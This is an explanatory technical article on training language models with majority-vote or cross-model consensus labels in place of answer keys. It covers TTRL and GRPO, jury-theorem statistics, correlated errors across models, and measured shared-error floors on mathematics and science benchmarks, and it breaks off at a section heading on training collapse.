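# Training AI models on agreement: where consensus can replace correct labels in mathematics, code, facts and reasoning chains

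## What is consensus-based training, and why did it start with mathematics?

Consensus-based training is a way to train a language model on questions that have no answer key. A training program puts the same question to one model many times, or to several models, finds the most common answer, and rewards every response that gives it. Researchers developed the method in 2025 on mathematics problems that end in a single number, and have since tried versions of it on computer programs, factual questions and the individual steps of an argument. It is easiest to understand as a small change to an older method that uses an answer key.

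### Training with an answer key

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution, so it can produce different solutions with different answers to the same question. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. A program samples several complete responses, or rollouts, from the model, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more probable and low-reward ones less so.

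Developers of chat assistants often train a second model to predict human preferences and use its scores as the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how an open family of language models was trained, gave the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to a simpler method, in which a function gives a fixed reward if the response is correct and nothing otherwise. Exactly half of the 29,946 prompts were mathematics problems, for which the program extracted the final answer from the response and compared it with the ground truth, meaning the correct answer regardless of any model's output. The other half were instructions with checkable constraints, each with its own small checking program.

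DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model with an accuracy reward based only on its final answers, not its reasoning. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its answer in a marked box, where a rule could compare it with the ground truth. For programming problems, the reward came from a verifier, a check outside the model that decides correctness, in this case a set of test cases. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

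DeepSeek-R1 and most work on consensus-based training turn rewards into weight updates with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor needed a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well a response ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with its siblings. If a question has $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

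$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The update makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantage depends only on how the rollout's reward compares with those of the other rollouts for the same question. If they all earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that question.

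RLVR is limited by its labels. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) splits the reward into two parts, a correct annotation and a reliable test of whether a response matches it. Software can easily test a short answer, but the annotation often needs a person who knows the answer, and such people make mistakes even in prominent datasets. The paper cites wrong labels in the image collection ImageNet and limited test coverage in the programming benchmark SWE-Bench.

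Labels are also "often prohibitively expensive" in practice, according to Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), who propose in *When Self-Belief Misleads* to buy them for only a few well-chosen questions. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*, name clinical diagnostics and aerospace engineering as fields where verified answers are hard to collect. Unlabelled questions may be plentiful in such fields, but, as *DE-Venus* (2026) notes, they cannot directly provide a verifiable reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worry that once a model matches or passes human experts in a field, reliable ground truth will become harder to get from people at any price. That concern is about the future, though, and the experiments mostly use problems whose answers are already known.

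### Self-consistency and three uses of agreement

Researchers used agreement in place of an answer key before anyone used it in this kind of training. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) improved a model's answers without changing its weights. The usual method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step and produces a single solution. They instead sampled 40 solutions to each problem, discarded the reasoning, and kept the most frequent final answer. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, this raised accuracy on the grade-school word problems of the GSM8K benchmark from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the solution did not help (74.1% at best).

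In one example from Wang and colleagues, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. The greedy solution subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled solution computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct reasoning reaches the same answer by different routes, while mistakes can produce almost any answer. This holds only under certain conditions.

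The same work names three things to do with agreement:

- **Choosing an answer.** Sample many solutions and return the winner of the vote.
- **Deciding when to abstain.** On GSM8K the share of samples behind the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, so a system can treat a low share as a warning and decline to answer.
- **Making a training label.** Treat the winning answer as correct and train the model on it. In 2022 this was a suggestion for future work.

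Here consensus supplies the training label, and errors do more harm than in the other two uses. If a vote picks the wrong answer for a user, that user gets one wrong answer and the model doesn't change. But when the vote supplies a pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it, a mistake makes the model more likely to produce the same wrong answer the next time it votes.

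### Test-time reinforcement learning

In April 2025, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues) used the majority answer in reinforcement learning. In TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning, the model trains on the questions it will later be tested on, but without their answers.

1. Sample 64 responses to a question from the current model.
2. Extract the final answer from each response and ignore the rest.
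3. Count the answers. The most frequent one is the majority answer, even if it has far less than half the votes, and it becomes the pseudo-label.
4. Keep 32 of the 64 responses for training. Give each a reward of 1 if its answer equals the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
5. Convert the rewards into advantages with GRPO and update the weights. When the question comes round again, the updated model holds a new vote.

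TTRL differs from RLVR only in replacing the ground truth $a$ with the winner of the vote, $\hat{a}$, so the reward is 1 when the extracted answer equals $\hat{a}$. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 rollouts from a small mathematics model for each of 83 competition problems, and the votes ranged from nearly unanimous to badly scattered. More rollouts make the vote steadier but do not correct a majority that is wrong to begin with.

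Suppose eight rollouts answer 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The majority answer is 12, so the five rollouts that gave it earn a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, which gives the advantages in the third column below. For comparison, the last column shows the advantages RLVR would assign if the correct answer were 15.

| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage with pseudo-label 12 | Advantage with ground truth 15 |
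|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 9 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

If 12 is correct, TTRL makes the same update without a label that RLVR makes with one. If 15 is correct, TTRL pushes down the two correct rollouts, and it pushes each of them harder than it pushes up any of the five that answered 12. Only the rollout that answered 9 still moves in the right direction.

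Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO gives larger advantages on questions where nearly all the rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. If the vote is seven to one and the lone rollout is correct, RLVR gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65, because a rare success should be strongly reinforced, while TTRL gives it −2.65.

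### What TTRL achieved in 2025

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each of four benchmarks. AIME 2024, AMC (another American school competition) and MATH-500 test mathematics, and GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table shows pass@1, the percentage chance that a single sampled response is correct, before and after training for five of their six main models.

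| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

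Two comparisons show why these results matter. The first is with the starting model's own majority vote. Older self-training methods trained a model to imitate those of its solutions that reached the majority answer, so the accuracy of the original vote seemed to be a ceiling. TTRL exceeded that ceiling on AMC, where the smallest model's average correctness over 16 samples (mean@16) ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original 16-sample majority vote. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to repeated voting, because the pseudo-labels improve as the model does. The second comparison is with training on the true answers to the same test questions, which is invalid as an evaluation but provides a useful upper limit. On MATH-500, the curves for Qwen2.5-Math-7B under the two training methods were close together. Later work by He and colleagues found the same early match on a larger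 training set, followed by a collapse as training continued.

Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish responses and state answers in the expected form, rather than from new mathematical ability. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 22.3% of the hardest. Because these rates are so close, many of the failures probably had a cause other than mathematical difficulty. Responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training, not far below the limit of 3,072, and 624 afterward. Accuracy rose to 71.2% on the easiest problems but only 39.2% on the hardest.

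That cannot explain all of the improvement, though. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already learned long-form reasoning from DeepSeek's data and had a budget of 32,768 tokens, still went from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME. A model does need some competence to begin with for voting to improve it, and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, which started at 0.8% on AIME, finished at zero. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, but the basic result has held up on newer small ones. When Bai and colleagues reran TTRL on Qwen3-4B, its average over four similar benchmarks rose from 31.7% to 54.0%.

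### Why mathematics was convenient

To take a vote among answers, a program must be able to tell which ones agree. A competition mathematics problem may take two pages to solve, but the result is one short expression, so two solutions agree if their last lines match. Wang et al. noted in 2022 that self-consistency applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set, and that extending it to open text would first require a good measure of whether two responses agree. He et al. describe much the same limit in training, where many general tasks have no suitable criterion for voting.

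Even in mathematics, counting votes takes some care. *Tulu 3* looked for the final answer to a MATH problem in three ways, because models often ignored the requested format, and this could change reported scores by up to 10 points. In a vote, a response isn't counted if the program fails to read its answer. Better text-matching code can fix this without anyone having to decide what agreement means.

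Wrong answers to mathematics problems also tend to differ from one another. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so two unrelated mistakes seldom produce the same one. As a result, many rewards can be correct even when the vote picks a wrong answer. Zuo and colleagues, who call this a "Lucky Hit", measured it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024. At the start of training, the pseudo-label chosen by the vote was correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those that the ground truth would have given. The untrained model's answers were so scattered that the most frequent one made up just 16.6% of the total. If that answer is wrong, most of the other responses are also wrong but differ from it, so they correctly receive a reward of 0.

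The 92% figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. When the pseudo-label is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer, and those rewards have the largest effect. If 16.6% of the rollouts in a group match the pseudo-label, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of about +2.24 and each of the others about −0.45. The accurate rewards of 0 mostly make answers that were already rare slightly less likely.

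Multiple-choice questions lack this protection because four options leave only three possible wrong answers. Most of the models in the table gained least on GPQA, which also has the table's only loss. The small number of wrong options may be only part of the reason, because the mathematics-trained models had little knowledge of science and started near the 25% expected from guessing.

Mathematics was also convenient because its benchmarks come with answer keys, although this makes it one of the fields that need label-free training least. Researchers could hide the key during training, then use it to check how often the vote had been right. The 37%, the 92% and the comparison with true-label training all depend on that key. In a field without labels, the same training run would produce a rising rate of agreement, but researchers would have no way to tell whether accuracy had risen with it.

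### Whose agreement counts

In TTRL, all the votes come from one model. This is called within-model agreement, or self-consistency. The alternative is cross-model agreement, among separately trained models that answer without seeing each other's work. In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), for example, two models each sample a group of responses to the same question, and each model is rewarded for matching the other's majority answer.

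In the eight-rollout case above, a second model whose majority answer was 15 would reverse the outcome, giving +1.73 to the two rollouts that answered 15 and −0.58 to the five that answered 12. If the second model also favoured 12, the update would be the same as TTRL's. So the second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and it can do harm where it is wrong and the first model was right. When Wang and colleagues pooled the answers of several models in 2022 to choose an answer, rather than to train a model, the result was much worse than resampling a single model.

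## When does agreement show that an answer is correct?

Agreement is evidence of correctness when each answer is likely to be right and errors are independent. Answers often share errors, whether they come from one model or several, and the vote count doesn't reveal whether they do. The statistics don't depend on the subject matter, so they apply to programs and factual claims as much as to mathematics.

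### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first result of this kind in 1785. In it, a jury chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each juror picks the correct option with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. If $p$ is above 1/2, a larger jury is more likely to be right (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 1 as it grows. If $p$ is below 1/2, that chance approaches 0.

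Voting amplifies the jurors' existing tendency to be right or wrong. With $p = 0.6$, one juror is right 60% of the time, a jury of 11 about 75% of the time, and a jury of 101 about 98% of the time. With $p = 0.4$, the figures are 40%, 25% and 2%.

The theorem depends heavily on independence. If 101 jurors all take their opinion from the same newspaper, the jury is right exactly as often as the newspaper, even if the jurors never talk to each other.

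*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that the theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are in fundamental tension. Repeated sampling from a language model is a clear example. For any one question, the samples are independent because the program makes a fresh random draw for each. But $p$ is then the model's chance of being right on that question, and a model that is right 90% of the time overall will still have questions where $p$ is below 1/2. Averaging over all the questions brings $p$ back to 0.9, but then the samples are no longer independent, because a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again.

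### Why more samples cannot repair a wrong majority

In their 2026 analysis of majority-vote pseudo-labels, Wang and colleagues look at one question at a time and split the error of a vote into two parts. Suppose a program could sample the model on a question without limit. The most frequent answer would then be the model's underlying majority. A vote among a limited number of rollouts can miss the correct answer in two ways:

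- **Sampling variation.** The sampled majority differs from the underlying one by chance.
- **A wrong underlying majority.** The model's most probable answer is itself incorrect.

For a question with only two possible answers, let $p$ be the chance that one rollout is correct and $m$ the number of rollouts. Let $V$ be the chance that the sampled majority differs from the underlying one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

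$$V \le e^{-2m(p - 1/2)^2}.$$

If $p$ is above 1/2, the pseudo-label is wrong with probability $V$, which shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. At $p = 0.7$, the upper bound on $V$ is 28% for 16 rollouts and 0.6% for 64. If $p$ is below 1/2, the pseudo-label is wrong with probability $1 - V$. At $p = 0.3$, the same bounds apply to the probability that the pseudo-label is right, so with 64 rollouts it is wrong at least 99.4% of the time. Using more rollouts on such a question makes the pseudo-label less likely to be right, because a smaller vote occasionally lands on the correct answer by luck.

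As more votes are added, the error rate over a set of questions therefore approaches the share of questions where $p$ is below 1/2. Wang and colleagues point out that this bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision, because a decisive majority looks the same whether its answer is right or wrong. Their training method targets only the sampling variation.

Training on majority answers improved a small mathematics model but not a weaker one. The first model trained on AMC problems with 16, 32 or 64 rollouts per question, and using more rollouts made both the pseudo-labels (the majority answers) and the model's improvement steadier. The weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on AIME 2025. The average share of its rollouts that gave the majority answer rose to nearly 100%, but the pseudo-labels' accuracy stayed near zero and the model's accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero.

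### How widely the wrong answers are spread

Most mathematics problems have more than two possible answers, so the correct answer can win with much less than half the votes, unlike in the two-answer case. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. A large enough vote picks the correct answer. If the model is still correct 40% of the time but gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, the vote picks the wrong answer, with 60% agreement instead of 40%.

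Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, turn this contrast into a threshold. Let $c$ be the probability of the correct answer and $b$ the probability of the most common wrong one. The errors are spread at level $L$ if

$$b \le \frac{1 - c}{L},$$

which means that no wrong answer accounts for more than $1/L$ of the model's errors. If the majority answer is wrong, the agreement behind it is $b$, and $b$ cannot exceed $1/L$. So if agreement is above $1/L$, the majority answer must be correct.

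If three wrong answers get 20% each, $L$ is 0.6/0.2 = 3 and the threshold is one third, which the correct answer exceeds with 40%. If a single wrong answer gets 60%, $L$ is 1 and the threshold is 100%, which no level of agreement can exceed.

A yes/no question always has $L = 1$ because it has only one wrong answer. So agreement alone can never show that the answer to a yes/no question is correct, even if every sample gives the same answer. More options allow a higher $L$ but don't guarantee it. A four-option question reaches $L = 3$ only if the model's errors are spread evenly across the three wrong options, and one tempting wrong option can reduce $L$ to 1.

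The threshold applies to the model's true probabilities. In a vote with few samples, the winner's share of the votes is on average higher than its true probability, because an answer wins partly by chance. Khanbayov and Kurban give the example of four answers with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. The winner's expected share is about 67% with two samples and 54% with eight.

More seriously, nobody can calculate $L$ without knowing the correct answer. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest measuring it on questions with known answers, then applying the threshold to unlabelled ones. They tried the measurement on charts. A program drew each dataset in eight styles, varying features such as the plotting library and colours but not the data, so the correct answer stayed the same. Three models that can read images then answered a question about each version.

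Where the majority answer was wrong, the median $L$ was 1.33 for two of the models and 1.50 for the third, which corresponds to thresholds of 75% and 67%. A certificate can't safely rely on the median, because it needs a value of $L$ that holds for every question, and $L$ was exactly 1 in 27–31% of these cases. Agreement was still informative, since the models were right 86–92% of the time in the group of charts with the highest agreement. That might be good enough for many uses, but it leaves roughly one confident answer in ten wrong.

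Training can also change $L$. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned one of the models on its own majority answers five times. On types of chart kept out of the training data, agreement rose in every run, while the accuracy of a single answer fell by 8 to 19 points. Training on a wrong majority answer concentrates errors that used to be scattered, so a threshold measured before training may no longer hold afterward. The experiment covers one model, one fine-tuning setup and synthetic charts, and Khanbayov and Kurban note that a similar method had improved results on natural images.

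### When several models fail together

A natural way to correct a single model's wrong majority answer is to add separately trained models. How much this helps depends first on error correlation, the degree to which the models fail on the same questions. If each model scores 1 on a question it gets wrong and 0 on one it gets right, the error correlation $\rho$ of two models is the ordinary correlation between their scores. If $\rho$ is 0, knowing that one model failed on a question gives no information about whether the other did. If $\rho$ is 1, they fail on exactly the same questions.

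For two models with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the chance that both fail on a question is

$$e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. Because these are yes/no questions, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. A model that accepts 10% of false claims and one that accepts 5% would jointly accept 0.5% of them if their errors were independent. If the first model also made all of the second's errors, they would jointly accept 5%, ten times as many, with no change in either model's accuracy. In tests of 15 open models on five datasets, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, even after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes.

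### Deriving the shared-error floor

Agreement may be better evidence of correctness when a question has more possible answers, because models that fail together may still give different wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) combines how often models fail together with how often they then choose the same wrong answer. The resulting formula gives the shared-error floor, the share of questions on which every model in a panel gives the same wrong answer. No rule based on agreement can catch these errors, because the panel is unanimous.

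The formula has four inputs: the number of models, $M$, and three averages that a researcher measures on labelled questions. These averages are the models' mean accuracy $a$, their error correlation $\rho$, and the rate $s$ at which a model that fails gives the shared wrong answer. The derivation has three steps.

1. **Give each question a difficulty.** Every model answers a given question correctly with the same probability $p$, and once $p$ is fixed the models succeed or fail independently. Across questions, $p$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with mean $a$ and a second parameter $k$ that controls how tightly the values cluster. The variance of $p$ is $a(1-a)/(k+1)$. Because difficulty is the only thing the models share, this variance is also the covariance of their errors, and dividing it by $a(1-a)$ gives a correlation of $1/(k+1)$. Setting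 $k = 1/\rho - 1$ therefore reproduces the measured correlation.
2. **Find how often all the models fail.** On a question with probability $p$, all $M$ models fail with probability $(1-p)^M$. Averaging over the Beta distribution gives a product with one factor for each model.
3. **Require the same wrong answer.** Each failing model gives the shared wrong answer with probability $s$, so all of them do so with probability $s^M$.

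The result is

$$\text{Floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

For four models with a mean accuracy of 0.7 and an error correlation of 0.47, $k \approx 1.13$. The first factor in the product is 0.30, the probability that any one model fails. Once one model has failed, the question is probably hard, so the probability that a second fails is 0.63. The probability is 0.75 for a third model after two failures and 0.81 for the last after three. Multiplying the four factors shows that all four models fail on about 11% of questions. If their errors were independent, the figure would be $0.3^4$, or about 0.8%.

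The floor then depends on $s$, the probability that a failing model gives the shared wrong answer. At $s = 0.5$, all four failing models give that answer in one case out of 16, and the floor is about 0.7%. At $s = 0.9$ it is about 7.5%. On yes/no questions $s$ is 1, and the floor is the full 11%.

According to the formula, adding models lowers the floor whenever $s$ is below 1. At $s = 0.9$, going from four models to eight cuts it from 7.5% to 2.9%. The formula is too optimistic if failing models are more likely to give the same wrong answer on some questions than on others. Suppose that on half of the questions every failing model gives the same wrong answer, and on the other half no two do. The average $s$ is 0.5, but the floor for four models is 5.7% instead of the 0.7% the formula gives, and using eight models lowers it only to 3.4%.

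The product also has a weakness, because pairwise correlations do not determine how often a whole panel fails. Suppose models A, B and C each fail on half of the questions, and no two of them have correlated errors. If all three are independent, they fail together on one question in eight. But if C fails exactly when A and B both fail or both succeed, every pair still has zero correlation, yet all three fail together on one question in four.

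Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and finds such a gap in practice. All 67 models in a pool failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%, while two statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1% and 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small count, and the failing models didn't necessarily give the same answer. Still, the result is a reason to use Liu's formula to understand what affects the floor, and to measure the floor directly wherever labels are available.

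### Measured floors

Liu measured the floor for a panel of four models, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, which each answered every question once. The table includes two benchmarks not yet described. OlympiadBench has olympiad-level mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with up to ten options each.

| Benchmark | Questions | Majority answer correct | Panel unanimous | Unanimous answers correct | Shared-error floor |
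|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| GPQA | 198 | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

The floor is a share of all questions, so when the panel is rarely unanimous, it can be small even if many of the unanimous answers are wrong. On GPQA the floor is 3.0%, but the panel was unanimous on only 26 questions and wrong on six of them. Using only the unanimous answers as training labels would therefore make 23% of the labels wrong. Using every majority answer would be far worse, because most of the majority's errors on GPQA are not unanimous and so don't count toward the floor.

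The perfect AIME scores are weak evidence because the panel was unanimous on only 16 problems, ten from 2024 and six from 2025. Getting all 16 right is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true error rate as high as 17%. MATH-500 is much stronger evidence, with only two errors in about 425 unanimous answers. The floor is not always low in mathematics, since it is higher for OlympiadBench than for GPQA.

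Liu examined each of the six unanimous errors on GPQA. Two were grading mistakes, in which the panel's answer was correct but in a different form from the answer key. Removing these two lowers the floor to 2.0% and raises the accuracy of the unanimous answers to 85%. In the other four, the models had followed the same convention or assumption. For example, all four models gave an enthalpy of formation as 1,900 kJ per mole, where the key had 11.44 kJ per gram. The two values are the same quantity in different units, so even this error is partly a disagreement about which unit the answer should be in. In another case, which looks more like a real mistake, the models set up a particle accelerator problem in the same way and all got 2,500 revolutions, where the key had 3,536.

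The MMLU-Pro figures need more caution. The panel's majority answer was correct on only 46% of the questions, but Chen measured 85% accuracy for one panel member, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a sample of 200 MMLU-Pro questions. A difference that large suggests a problem with the prompts or the grading. Chen had to regrade his own results because a faulty answer extractor had thrown off one model's measured accuracy by 26 points. If Liu's program marked some correct unanimous answers as wrong, the true floor is below 14.3%.

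The formula with a single shared wrong answer failed badly on MMLU-Pro, where it predicted a floor of 41%. MMLU-Pro questions often have several tempting wrong options, and models that answer incorrectly split among them. Liu therefore replaced $s^M$ with a sum, $s_1^M + s_2^M + \dots$, with one term for each common wrong answer. The prediction for MMLU-Pro fell to 15.5%, and the average error of the predicted floor across seven benchmarks fell from 4.6 percentage points to 0.9. The new formula still underestimated the floor on OlympiadBench, predicting 2.2% when the measured floor was 4.0%.

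Liu also tested a stronger panel, using Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to choose among 12 solutions by Qwen3-235B. On AIME 2024, the solution with the most support from this panel was correct 56.7% of the time, against 36.7% for Qwen's own majority vote. On GPQA, the panel scored 35.9% and the majority vote 33.3%. Agreement among near-frontier models of mid-2026 was therefore still a better sign of correctness than agreement among one model's samples. The stronger panel only matched the original panel's score on GPQA, partly because Qwen had produced a correct solution for only 53% of those questions.

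### How different are different models?

Liu compared three ways to build a panel, and their error correlations ranked as expected. The last column is the average over the five benchmarks.

| Panel | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of one model | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Models from one family | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
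| Models from different families | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Using several models instead of one lowered the correlation on every benchmark, so that result is solid. The further drop from using different model families is not well established, because it appeared only on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, and the 30 problems of AIME 2024 account for most of the difference in the means.

Gorbett and colleagues also found that pairing models from different families helps little. When they used a simple classifier to read each model's judgment from its internal activations, cross-family pairing lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose slightly. In their two-model formula, correlation accounts for only part of the overlap in errors, and the rest comes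 from the models' individual error rates. A more accurate second model can therefore help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

Lower correlation doesn't always produce a better vote. Liu compared votes among several samples from one model with votes among the same number of different models, keeping average accuracy equal. On AIME 2024, the different models did better by 12.5 to 16.7 points. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, their advantage ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

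Correlated errors limit the value of a large panel even more clearly in numerical estimation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines Fermi estimates, rough calculations of quantities that are hard to look up. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. If $n$ estimates all have pairwise correlation $r$, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging $n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.59, thirty estimates are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, and an unlimited number to only 1.7. Mistakes in the answer key could also make every model look wrong in the same direction, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the result only slightly.

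The broadest evidence on shared wrong answers comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which uses multiple-choice results from 71 models on the HELM leaderboard and 349 on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, averaged over all pairs of models. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

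Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but so did more accurate models. On HELM, the regression by Kim and colleagues implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, would give the same answer on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. Better models make fewer errors, which lowers the panel's error floor, but a larger share of the remaining errors are identical.

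Part of this pattern may come from the questions rather than the models. Strong models get the easy questions right, and the ones they still miss may have an especially tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. If so, comparing their agreement with random choice makes the models look more alike than they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each pair of models, it estimates from all the other models how often two wrong answers to the same question match, and measures only the agreement beyond that. This baseline is better for telling whether two particular models are unusually similar. But the raw agreement rate still matters to anyone using a vote as a label, because when every model chooses the same wrong option, the label is wrong whether the question or the models' similarity caused the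 agreement.

Measurements from 2026 also show a high rate of shared errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes/no questions about the features of the world's writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, so the rate of shared errors was at least 5.7%.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given on about 14% of them, and without labels there was no way to tell from the vote which minority to trust.

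## Is another model's majority answer a better label than the learner's own?

Another model's majority answer is usually a better label than the learner's own, but the measured advantage is small and depends on the other model being right where the learner is wrong. Training a model on its own majority answer reinforces whichever answer it already gives most often, and in long runs this can destroy its accuracy. Labels from a second model can interrupt that reinforcement, but they can also train the learner to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

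### Why training on one's own majority is self-confirming

Yang and colleagues, whose Co-RL method rewards each of two models for matching the other's majority answer, also worked out what happens when a model learns from its own. Take one question with two possible answers, and let $p$ be the model's chance of giving the correct one. The training program samples an odd number $K$ of rollouts, of which $C$ are correct, and rewards the ones that match the majority. If each GRPO update is very small, $p$ changes on average at the rate

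$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}\left(C-\frac{K}{2}\right)\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The sign is +1 if the correct answer wins the vote and −1 if it loses. The square-root term is the strength of the push, which is zero for a unanimous vote because GRPO learns nothing from equal rewards.

With three rollouts, only two-to-one votes change the model, and the change is equally large whichever answer wins. When the probability of a correct answer is $p = 0.6$, the correct answer wins two to one in 43.2% of votes and loses two to one in 28.8%, so $p$ tends to rise. At $p = 0.4$ these percentages swap, and $p$ tends to fall. Each change makes another in the same direction more likely. Accuracy on a question therefore goes to 100% if it starts above 50%, and to zero if it starts below. The same happens with more rollouts.

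*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for questions with more than two possible answers, rewarding the model's most probable answer drives that answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is correct.

On this account, training only teaches a model to give its majority answer in a single sample. TTRL did better in practice, probably because the equation treats each question separately, while a real model can apply what it learns from one question to another. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a small mathematics model trained on AMC problems learned to solve some that its original vote had missed, possibly because related problems share reasoning. It got worse at others, which the paper attributes to repeated rewards for a wrong majority.

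### How training collapses

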